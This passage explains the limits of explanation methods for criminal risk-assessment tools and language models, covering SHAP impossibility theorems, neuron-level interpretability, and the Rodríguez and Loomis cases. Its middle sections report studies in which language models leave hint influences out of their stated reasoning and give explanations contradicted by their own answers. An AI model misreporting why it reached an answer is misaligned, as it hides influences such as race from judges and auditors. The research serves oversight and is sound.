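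A faithful explanation can also be uninformative. An explanation that only repeats a person's score matches the model perfectly but rules out nothing about anyone else's score. To count as informative, it only has to rule out something about another person's score, which is a low bar for a document that a defendant is supposed to use.

### What complexity does to each method

Günther and colleagues prove that the common explanation methods do not meet this standard when the model may be arbitrarily complex. In this table, a method marked "uninformative" is uninformative for every model in the class and practically every person.

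| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function, even one with a limit on its slope | the slope has a limit and cannot change too fast |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with some exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with no exceptions | | the model is a decision tree, whatever its depth |
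| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | any smooth function, or a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual that is certainly the nearest | | the model is a smooth function or a tree, whatever its complexity |

The proof for gradients is the easiest to follow. It shows that the gradient at a defendant's record doesn't rule out any scores that a rival model gives to a finite list of other people, even if the rival has a different gradient there, as long as it gives the defendant the same score. We can draw a circle around the defendant's record small enough to leave out everyone on the list. We then use the real model near the center, keep the rival outside the circle, and join the two smoothly in between. The patched model has the real model's score and gradient for the defendant, and the rival's scores for everyone on the list. The construction fails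 if the gradient can only change slowly, because a different gradient at the defendant's record would also change the scores of people nearby.

SHAP can also be fooled, even though it averages over records far from the defendant's. Apart from the overall average, the SHAP values depend only on records that share at least one exact value with the defendant's. A deep enough tree can give each person on the list a tiny leaf of their own that contains no such record, and can then score those people in any way. SHAP fails even for scores that add up a separate contribution from each measure, if those contributions can take any shape. For a 23-year-old defendant, it correctly reports how much being 23 adds to the score compared with the average, but it doesn't show what being 24 would add.

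A limit on depth restores the guarantee because it caps the number of leaves. A tree of depth 3 has at most 8 leaves, so it cannot fit an arbitrary list of scores for more than 8 people. A tree of depth 20 can have over a million leaves, so the argument needs a sample of more than a million people. The guarantee still holds at that depth, but I would not expect it to help a defendant.

Anchors and counterfactuals depend on a guarantee that agencies can rarely give. An anchor with a few exceptions doesn't show where they lie, so they could include anyone on the list. At least some of the anchors for recidivism models in the previous section had exceptions. A counterfactual is informative if no smaller change would alter the result, because everyone closer to the defendant than the counterfactual record must then have the same classification as the defendant. Günther and colleagues point out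 that, in practice, software searches for a close record with a different result and stops without proof that it is the closest. For a tool with a handful of whole-number measures, an agency could prove this by running every closer record through the tool.

Collecting more explanations does not help. Suppose a public defender's office pools the SHAP explanations of a thousand clients, all scored by the same tool. The office learns a good deal from the thousand scores, but if the tool may be a decision tree of any depth, it can learn nothing certain from the explanations beyond what the scores already show. This limit holds even if the agency is honest, since the theorems assume that the provider computes the explanations exactly and does not wish to mislead.

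The definition requires certainty. If 95 out of 100 plausible models with these SHAP values would lower the score after a correction, the definition still says that the defendant has learned nothing, because the other five would not. Most people would say that the defendant has learned something. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from high probability to future work. Courts often act on less than certainty, and a developer who fits a model to real records is unlikely to produce one that behaves differently only near a single defendant's record. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether explanations of trained models do better than the worst case.

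### What SHAP values cannot test

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that when a model may be moderately complex, the points attributed to a feature don't establish how changing that feature would affect the score. For example, a defendant may read that a prior arrest added 15 points and the neighborhood added zero. It doesn't follow that removing the arrest would lower the score or that the neighborhood makes no difference, though the defendant will probably draw both conclusions.

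Their theorem covers every feature attribution method with two properties, which they call completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the measures' shares add up to the gap between the person's score and the average. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate contributions from each measure, each measure's share depends only on its own contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method often used on neural networks, have both properties.

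They treat the reader of an explanation as someone running a test between two hypotheses, for example that the score rises with a measure or that it falls. The test's specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Both figures are for the least favorable model. For any test that uses only the attributions,

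$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already achieves equality.

A measure's share depends on the average score across the population, so changing the scores of people unlike the defendant can give that share any value, however the model treats people similar to the defendant. If the model uses only one measure, its share is the person's score minus the average. A defendant with two prior arrests and a risk of 30 percent, in a population that also averages 30 percent, gets a share of zero for arrests, even though one arrest fewer might cut the risk to 10 percent. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that made the mistake of taking near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

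SHAP could fail in the worst case and still work well on ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues examined those too. For a family of simple curves with one randomly chosen coefficient, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images, and checked whether attributions could predict the effect of changing a measure by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, but nothing indicated in advance when they would. None of the datasets concerned crime, and the closest was on credit approval. The results are still decent evidence that the problem identified by the theorem is not limited to contrived models.

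The proposed alternative is to run the model repeatedly. In one worked example with 10 measures, about 20,000 runs give a more than 90 percent chance of detecting whether the output is sensitive to small changes, with no false alarms, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. A defendant who wants to test one specific correction needs only one run.

Rudin's argument that a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere also has a mathematical counterpart. According to *The Query Channel* (2026), Rao proved that an explanation much simpler than its model must make errors too large to neglect. Simplicity here is measured by the length of the shortest program that can compute the explanation or the model. *The Query Channel* adds a separate limit for methods such as LIME, which alter records and note how the model scores them. Even if a simple and accurate explanation exists,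 those scores may provide too little information to find it.

### Ranking arrests against convictions

All of these results concern one fixed model. Retraining a model can reverse the ranking of closely related measures, as the previous section described. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads prove that a ranking of strongly correlated measures often cannot avoid such reversals without giving up something else.

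Prior arrests and prior convictions make a good example, since people with many of one tend to have many of the other. Suppose an agency wants to publish a ranking of its tool's measures by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values across many people. Caraker and colleagues consider three properties that it might want:

- **Faithful:** arrests rank above convictions whenever the model gives arrests more credit.
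- **Stable:** the ranking is the same whichever training run produced the model.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair, without ties. (This has nothing to do with SHAP shares adding up to the score.)

Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on arrests than convictions, and another produces a model that relies more on convictions. A complete ranking has to put either arrests or convictions higher, say arrests. If the ranking is stable, it also puts arrests higher for the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model puts convictions higher, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

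The proof checker Lean has verified this proof, which assumes that training can produce both models. This assumption is related to predictive multiplicity, except that the models disagree about which measure matters more instead of about people. It fails if the measures are uncorrelated, if training always yields the same model, or if the training method has a built-in bias toward one measure. It also requires the two measures to be about equally useful for prediction. In a set of 32,581 loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age mattered about three times as much and always ranked higher.

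Gradient boosting, a popular way to train models on tables of data, can make the premise true. It builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on arrests, it captures much of the information that arrests share with convictions, leaving less for convictions to explain in later trees. With a different random subset of the data, the first split might be on convictions instead. In an idealized calculation where the two measures have correlation $\rho$, the one used first gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as much credit as the other, or about five times as much when $\rho=0.9$. In simulations at that correlation, the ratio was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees, but that is still enough to determine which measure ranks higher.

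Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted models on each of 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one correlated pair of measures, three or more of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about which of the two ranked higher. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 percent) were unstable. The share was 35 percent among datasets with fewer than 20 measures and 93 percent among those with 20 to 99.

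They regard 68 percent as a lower bound, because a test with 20 models will often miss a pair that flips only occasionally. That seems too confident, because one unstable pair is enough to count a whole dataset as unstable, and a dataset with many features can have hundreds of correlated pairs. They calculate that a pair whose order flips in only 5 percent of models has a 7.5 percent chance of looking unstable, so some datasets with many features were probably counted by chance. The datasets also come mostly from a collection for testing machine learning methods, which may not resemble a probation department's records.

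Switching to a different type of model adds another source of disagreement between explanations, and more data will not remove it. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* proves that decision trees and linear models continue to rank measures differently, even when they classify everyone alike, if the effect of one measure on the real outcome depends on another. For example, a prior arrest might raise the chance of rearrest more for young people than for older ones. The theorem does not apply if the effects simply add up.

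### Averaging many models

Giving up completeness makes stability possible. Caraker and colleagues recommend training perhaps 25 models with different random starting points and averaging their SHAP values. If arrests and convictions are interchangeable, their average SHAP values converge and the agency reports a tie. On simulated data, averaging cut the rate at which correlated measures swapped places from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent.

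Some pairs need more models before their order becomes stable. The order of two nearly identical tumor measurements still flipped 30 percent of the time with 25 models and stopped flipping only with 50. That last result may not mean much, since there were only 50 models to draw from.

In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five overlapping measures of income, 43 percent of rejected applicants had a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models was used. Averaging gave each of these applicants a stable reason.

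A stable reason may still be the wrong one for a defendant. The court used one model, and if that model gives arrests heavy weight, arrests raised this defendant's score, whatever 24 other models would have done. Reporting a tie would hide that. For questions about a specific model, Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting that model's SHAP values with a warning. Averages are better suited to a legislature that wants to know which measures matter for prediction in general.

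The same distinction limits one of their more alarming conclusions, that using SHAP to check a model for reliance on a proxy for race can amount to a coin flip. The result can vary from one retrained model to another. An auditor who examines the model actually in use gets the same attributions every time, provided the method involves no random sampling, and then only has to determine what those attributions can test.

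### Whether risk tools meet the assumptions

Northpointe describes the COMPAS risk scores as linear equations, and most of these limits do not apply to a linear equation. Its gradient and a single score determine the whole function. Bilodeau and colleagues exempt linear models from their theorem because attributions recover these models. The one exception is that when a person exactly matches the group's average on a measure, its SHAP value is zero, whatever its weight. A formula with fixed weights also ranks its measures the same way every time, at least until someone refits it.

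The defendant has to know that the tool is linear, however, and whether COMPAS is linear remains in dispute. Being nearly linear is not enough for a guarantee. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become uninformative if a straight line may have wiggles, however small, because a wiggle can have any slope. This is mostly a weakness of gradients, since LIME fits a line across a wider neighborhood and wiggles that small would hardly affect it.

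Learned models that use dozens of measures, especially neural networks and large collections of decision trees, come closer to meeting the conditions of the theorems that prove limits on explanations. Michigan has disclosed too little about its new prison classification system for outsiders to tell which theorems apply to it.

The negative theorems assume measures that vary continuously, so that practically no two people share a value. Few risk tools fit this assumption exactly, because they use measures such as age in years and number of arrests, and thousands of people have exactly two prior arrests. Bilodeau and colleagues expect their result to carry over to measures with more than a few possible values, which would include age but not a yes/no answer. If every measure has only a few values, the model amounts to a table with one score for each combination of values, and Günther and colleagues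 prove that SHAP is informative for such models. The guarantee can fail if two measures always move together, as arrests and convictions would if every arrest led to a conviction, because SHAP then depends partly on the model's scores for combinations that never occur.

The toy models are tables with four cells, so we can work out how much the defendant learns from SHAP. Let $t$ be the defendant's risk, in percent, after the arrest record is corrected. Since the two SHAP values are equal, an older person with a prior arrest must also have a risk of $t$. Because the average risk is 30, an older person without a prior arrest has a risk of $60-2t$. No risk can be below zero, so $t$ is at most 30. The explanation therefore narrows the possible range of the corrected risk from 0 to 100 percent down to 0 to 30 percent, but the court's threshold is 25 percent, so the defendant still does not know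 whether to pursue the correction.

If the agency also discloses that the model is a weighted sum, only $t=30$ remains, and the defendant knows that this correction alone will not change the classification. Günther and colleagues recommend supplementing explanations with this kind of information, such as how complex the model is or how quickly its output can change. They leave open how much of it a recipient would need to draw a useful conclusion from an explanation.

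## Explaining neural networks and language models from the inside

LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals all work from outside the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead study the numbers inside a neural network as it runs. This should avoid some of the limits described in the previous section, because someone who can see the whole computation does not have to infer it from a few outputs. Mechanistic interpretability matters for learned models, including language models, which write text by predicting one word or word fragment (a token) at a time.

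A language model could influence a criminal sentence even if no court adopts it as a risk tool. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) describes how this could happen. Staff could use the model to fill in a risk assessment form, which could produce a rating that is too high and contribute to a decision to imprison someone.

### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

A neural network is a stack of layers, each containing many neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and turns the sum into one number, its activation. It "fires" when its activation is far from zero. In a language model, every token has a running list of numbers, and a neuron that fires adds its own fixed pattern to the list. The final list determines which token comes next.

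The obvious way to understand a neural network is to find out what makes each neuron fire. For years this seemed hopeless, because many neurons fired for unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Researchers turned instead to directions, which are patterns spread across the whole list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites the list as a sum of a few of them:

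$$h\approx\sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $h$ is the list, $d_i$ is a direction and $a_i$ is how strongly that direction is present. Training pushes almost every $a_i$ to zero, so only a few directions describe any one token. A researcher then looks at the texts where a direction is strongest and names the direction, for example "legal language". Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built dictionaries of up to 34 million directions for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model.

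The dictionary is itself a trained model of the network, and its contents depend partly on the training run. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders and imitate what a layer of neurons computes. Many of the learned directions were copies of single neurons, and the rest varied between training runs. Two expert witnesses who each trained a dictionary could therefore break the same output into different parts without either making a mistake.

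### Testing an explanation by changing the part

The name that a researcher gives a neuron or direction is only a hypothesis. To test it, the researcher changes that one activation partway through a run of the model and lets the rest of the computation continue. Setting the activation to zero switches the neuron or direction off, and adding to it is called steering. If switching off a direction that supposedly represents youth leaves a young defendant's rating unchanged, the direction probably did not affect that rating. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a few neurons that link a city to its state and reports that steering them changed the model's answer.

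Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used interventions of this kind to evaluate SHAP in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They studied GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model, using a dictionary of 32,768 directions for one of its layers. They trained classifiers on those directions to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then used SHAP to divide each classifier's score among the directions. Finally, they steered 116 of the directions one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in how likely it was to produce "wonderful" rather than "awful" as the next word.

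Directions with larger SHAP values tended to have larger effects, but the correlation was only 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. SHAP's correlations with whether a direction pushed toward "wonderful" or "awful" were slightly negative and not statistically significant, while the linear classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.41. For the neural network, SHAP and two gradient-based methods correlated far more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than any of them did with the interventions. An expert therefore can't show a court that an explanation is right just by reporting that three methods agree.

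Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP was fairly good at picking out the directions that had changed, scoring 0.79 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.52 when they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, and a deletion is the kind of change a defendant is asking about when they want an arrest removed from the record.

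The test is slightly unfair to SHAP because SHAP was explaining the classifiers, while the interventions acted on GPT-2. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from differences between those models. SHAP values for individual sentences also kept some information about direction that averaging removed, though the correlations were no higher than about 0.14. The test covered only one layer of one small model, which is limited evidence for any conclusion about newer models.

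### The case for reading neurons directly

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. It counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90 percent of these halves in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

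A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer evidence. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, a second model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

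At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron responded to two very different Johns, the Gospel writer and a password cracker called John the Ripper, and it added "John" to the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also switched neurons off to see how models store facts, and usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

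The parts of a model may be readable, but there are a great many of them. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9 percent rise in error. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, 320 neurons per layer stay on for each token. For a pre-sentence report of 2,000 words, that comes to at least 640,000 activations in every layer. Researchers can narrow these down to the ones that most affected a particular rating, but they have to choose what to leave out, and the defense would want to know how they chose.

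For now, neurons seem more useful to auditors than to defendants. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the task. It also reports that neurons help auditors find hidden behaviors in modified models. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead. A vendor that claims to have trained a model to disregard race should expect an auditor to check whether the training only hid the model's use of race.

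Two of the leading research teams have also moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes Anthropic's shift toward work that could help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025. Achieving the earlier goal would also have produced a full account of how a model reached a particular result, although neither team was working for the courts.

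### Why stated reasons may not be the causes

Users can ask a language model to explain its answer. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and any of them can add an explanation afterward, though an explanation written afterward cannot have caused the answer. Models generate both kinds of text one token at a time, as they do all text. Nothing in that process guarantees that a stated reason, such as "because of two prior arrests", matches what raised the rating.

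*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that a model can report only some of its internal processing. A much larger amount is automatic. If a defendant's neighborhood affected the rating only through the automatic processing, the written reasons could omit it without any attempt to deceive.

*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) gives an example from COMPAS data in which two chains of thought both end in "high risk", but only one makes the defendant's race a core part of the reasoning. A judge who saw only the other chain could not tell whether race had affected the result.

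Researchers measure the mismatch between a model's stated reasoning and what influenced its answer by adding a known influence to the prompt. In the version that *CRoS* (2026) describes, they choose questions that a model answers correctly, add a hint suggesting a wrong answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. They count how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed that models often leave such cues out of their reasoning, and Chen and colleagues later found low rates of disclosure even in models built to reason at length.

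The largest of these counts, in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), covers 10,506 answers influenced by a hint. Both the chain of thought and the final answer mentioned the hint in 32.4 percent of cases, only the chain of thought did in 55.4 percent, and neither did in 11.8 percent. Even in the chain of thought, the hint may be mentioned with no indication that it decided the answer. An agency that keeps only the final answer therefore discards the more informative record.

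*Lie to Me* (2026) found that acknowledgment of hints varied widely between model families, and that models acknowledged hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. In a probation office, social pressure might be a note in the file saying that a supervisor expects a high rating. Models' written reasoning may also become less complete as they improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

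### How much stated reasons help with prediction

Hint tests are designed to catch models out, so a poor result does not make ordinary explanations worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short profiles of people and asked, for example, whether an employee would soon leave a company. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar person, who differed in at most two measures, both with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

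$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with scores between 11 and 37 percent. In absolute terms, predictions became 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some real information about how it works.

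Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong after seeing them. In one traffic dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2's answer was to go straight, and its stated reason was the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, its answer was to swerve.

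This is probably the most relevant evidence for sentencing, because the profiles resemble the input to a risk assessment tool. It is more encouraging than the hint tests. On income predictions, explanations were no more likely to mislead when race, sex or age changed than when these stayed the same, so there was little sign that explanations were especially likely to hide bias. But for the larger models, roughly one explanation in 14 was highly misleading.

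### Evidence from legal text

Legal reasoning offers another way to test a model's explanations, because it names an authority for its conclusion. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave language models the facts of European human rights cases and asked whether Article 8, on private and family life, had been violated. They then asked the same question about Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment, with the same facts. They ran similar tests on American cases and on contracts. When told to name the governing authority, the models named the right one in 66.7 to 100 percent of responses. On the European cases, changing the article changed the verdict only 31.0 to 58.6 percent of the time.

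Some verdicts should stay the same, since the facts may breach both articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the correct answers differ. For contracts this left only twelve cases per model, and the verdict changed in 50.0 to 66.7 percent of them. A model that applied both clauses correctly would have changed its verdict every time, so an unchanged verdict means that the model got one of the two questions wrong. It might have ignored the clause or misapplied it. Either way, naming the right clause is poor evidence that a model applied it correctly.

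Most of the tests used 30 cases per model, so the percentages are rough. In one control, rewording the question without changing its meaning altered between 13.8 and 23.3 percent of verdicts on the European cases, which is worrying in itself.

SHAP has problems with legal text too. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a small legal language model on judgments from the European Court of Human Rights and added a step meant to reduce bias. The step left accuracy unchanged and did not make the results fairer. But it made SHAP's explanations worse in all five training runs, because the prediction became harder to reproduce from only the words SHAP ranked highest. An auditor who inferred from the changed explanations that the bias had changed would have been wrong.

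Lawyers may not be satisfied with such explanations either. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) asked experts about passages that software had picked out as the reasons for predicted outcomes in the same court's cases, and the experts disagreed with the selections. Language models could not reliably replace the experts because they often assessed the same document inconsistently.

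### Language models with built-in attributions

If explanations added later are unreliable, a developer could build the explanation into the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, proposed this in August 2026 and trained a model called Steerling-8B to show that it works. They labeled more than a trillion tokens of text with concepts from a library of over 33,000. They then placed a layer of concepts just before the model's output, so that the score for each possible next token is a sum. In outline:

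$$\ell_y=\sum_k c_k\,(e_k^\top W_y)+r^\top W_y$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the score for token $y$, $c_k$ is how strongly concept $k$ is present, $e_k$ is that concept's direction, and $W_y$ holds the output weights for the token. The last term, which contains $r$, covers everything the named concepts don't capture.

Each concept's share of the score is exact because the model computes the score by adding the shares. If a concept such as "criminal history" contributes 2 points to the score for the word "high", setting that concept to zero in this layer removes exactly 2 points. Steerling-8B is also trained to fill in hidden words, so a hidden word is a normal input for it. This makes testing the effect of removing a word safer than with SHAP, which may have to score unrealistic combinations of personal characteristics.

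The performance loss from interpretability is modest. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10 percent of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The loss did not grow as the models got larger, which weakens the argument that courts must accept opacity to get good performance from a language model.

However, the exact sum covers only the last part of the computation. The earlier layers, which turn a defendant's file into concept strengths, are still an ordinary neural network. The sum would show how much "criminal history" contributed to the word "high", but not whether deleting one disputed arrest would have weakened that concept. The concepts are also labeled automatically, and one labeled "employment" could still act as a proxy for race.

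### What the defense would need

A legally useful explanation would have to address objections like those in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about COMPAS. According to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), the defendant argued that nobody could investigate COMPAS's accuracy because it was proprietary, that using it violated the right to an individualized sentence, and that it took gender into account.

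Examining the model's internals would help mainly with the objection about gender. An expert could switch off the neurons that represent gender and see whether this defendant's score changed. Checking the model's accuracy requires comparing its predictions with records of what people later did. Whether a sentence is individualized depends largely on how the judge used the score.

Even the gender test requires the defense to have the model's weights, the exact version and instructions that produced the rating, and an expert with enough computing power to run it. Much of the recent work on neurons uses models that anyone can download, such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma, but a vendor can keep its own model's weights secret. With full access, the expert might report that a neuron raised the rating and that it appears to represent being male. The prosecution could dispute that interpretation, and the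 court would still have to decide whether a neuron's effect on a rating amounts to taking gender into account.

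## What a list of measures establishes and what courts have accepted

A defendant may be able to find out whether a tool uses sex without seeing the model's weights or having an expert switch off its neurons. If the vendor names every measure the tool uses and sex is not among them, the tool does not use sex directly. A list of measures shows little about how a score works, but it supports several firm conclusions if it is complete (the tool uses nothing else) and true (every measure on it can change the score). A list of COMPAS's supposed 137 factors would not be true in this sense, since only 25 items affect its general recidivism score.

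### What follows from a complete and true list

With a complete list of $k$ measures, the score $s$ depends only on the values recorded for the person, $x_1,\dots,x_k$:

$$s=f(x_1,\dots,x_k)$$

Even if the vendor keeps the rule $f$ secret, two people with the same recorded values get the same score. The list for the toy models has two entries, being under 25 and having a prior arrest, so each model assigns the same risk to two 23-year-olds without prior arrests, even if only one of them has a job. Whether that risk is 20 or 30 percent cannot be determined from the list. A measure that is not on the list can also affect the score indirectly through one that is, as race can when the list includes neighborhood.

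The list should also include the comparison group used to convert a COMPAS sum into a rank. If the agency compares women with women and men with men, a man and a woman with identical answers can get different ranks, so sex affects the rank even though it has no weight in the sum.

People who can also see the values recorded for them can look for mistakes, and the exact wording of the questions matters for this too. One question in the COMPAS report in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) was how many times the defendant had been arrested as an adult or juvenile, counting only criminal arrests. The recorded answer was 12. Someone who sees both the question and the answer can check them against police records, which isn't possible with only the heading "criminal history" and a rating. A SHAP value doesn't help find such mistakes, because SHAP takes the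 recorded number of arrests as given, whether or not it is correct.

A list of measures is enough to support some objections. In 2014 Eric Holder, then US attorney general, warned against sentencing people on the basis of their education, socioeconomic background or neighborhood. A defendant who agrees and finds education on the list can object without knowing its weight, because on this view it should have none. The defendant would need to know the weight to argue that a legitimate measure counts for too much.

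A judge can use the list of measures to see what the score leaves out. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections expects its staff to disagree with a computed score in about 10 percent of cases because of circumstances the tool does not pick up. Without the list, nobody can tell which circumstances those are. If the list does not include health, for example, a judge knows that the score does not directly account for a defendant's recent stroke.

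The list also helps a judge avoid counting the same fact twice. For someone who already knows all the listed values and what they imply, the score adds nothing:

$$P(\text{rearrest}\mid x_1,\dots,x_k,s)=P(\text{rearrest}\mid x_1,\dots,x_k)$$

Few judges know how often people with a particular record are rearrested, so they can still learn something about the record from a score. But the score is not a further fact about the defendant. A judge who becomes more pessimistic because of 12 arrests, and again because of a high score that those arrests helped produce, has counted the arrests twice.

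### Evidence that a list is complete

A vendor's assurance is the weakest evidence that a list of measures is complete. A single pair of people can disprove the claim if they have the same values on every listed measure but different scores from the same version of the tool. Pairs with matching scores support the claim but don't prove it. Exact matches on 25 measures will be rare in real records, so an auditor would do better to invent records, keeping the listed answers fixed and changing everything else in the file. The auditor would need to be able to run the tool but would not need its code.

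How staff enter information can reveal much about which measures the software could use. If an officer types answers into a form and the software has no other source of data, the form contains every measure it could use. If the software also draws on a police database, an auditor has to find out what data it takes from there.

Recalculation is more convincing. When the weights and the rule are public, anyone can calculate scores from the listed values and compare them with the official ones. If they always agree, no hidden measure made a difference in those cases. This is the best evidence for a list, but it requires the fuller disclosure that vendors try to avoid by offering the list. A code review can also show what the program reads, if the reviewer sees the version that the agency uses. Without either, an employee might still reveal an omission. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the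 Age of Artificial Intelligence* recommends protecting whistleblowers as one way around corporate secrecy.

Showing that the list is true takes, for each measure, two records that differ only in that measure and receive different scores. A SHAP value of zero is not enough to show that a measure has no effect on the score.

A list of measures is much less useful for a language model that reads a whole case file. The only accurate entry might be "the pre-sentence report", which would not rule out any part of the report as an influence, even the officer's choice of adjectives.

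### Glenn Rodríguez's parole hearings

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner at the Eastern Correctional Facility in upstate New York, found a wrong answer among the inputs to his COMPAS assessment. According to *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), a New York Times opinion essay by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, the parole board turned him down in 2016 because of a high score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. Because Northpointe kept the weights secret, he could not explain how much the error mattered or persuade anyone to fix it. In 2017 he went back to the board with the same score, argued for release in spite of it, and left prison in mid-May.

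The essay argues for limits on trade secrecy, and its account of the case quotes neither Rodríguez nor the board. Its claim that the first board refused to release him because of the score is hard to assess. The same score did not prevent his release a year later, so the first board may have had other reasons, or the second may have given the score less weight.

The account is still useful evidence about disclosure. Rodríguez knew enough about what had gone into his score to find the mistake. What he lacked was a way to show its effect. For a weighted sum, the weight would have been enough:

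$$\Delta s=w_i\,(x_i^{\text{correct}}-x_i^{\text{recorded}})$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of the disputed measure, and $\Delta s$ is the change in the sum. He would also have needed the table that turns sums into ranks, since a small change in the sum may not change the rank.

The agency could have found the error's effect without revealing any weights by entering the corrected answer and running COMPAS again, so trade secrecy is a poor excuse for leaving an error in place. Making a prisoner prove that an error matters before anyone corrects it is also unreasonable, because only the agency and the vendor can run the tool. A corrected score might not have changed the board's decision, but the board would have had an accurate record.

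### What the Wisconsin court accepted in *State v. Loomis*

In the leading American decision on secret risk scores, the court held that being able to check the answers was enough, within limits. Prosecutors in La Crosse County said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included high COMPAS scores for pretrial misconduct, general recidivism and violence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of 11 years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

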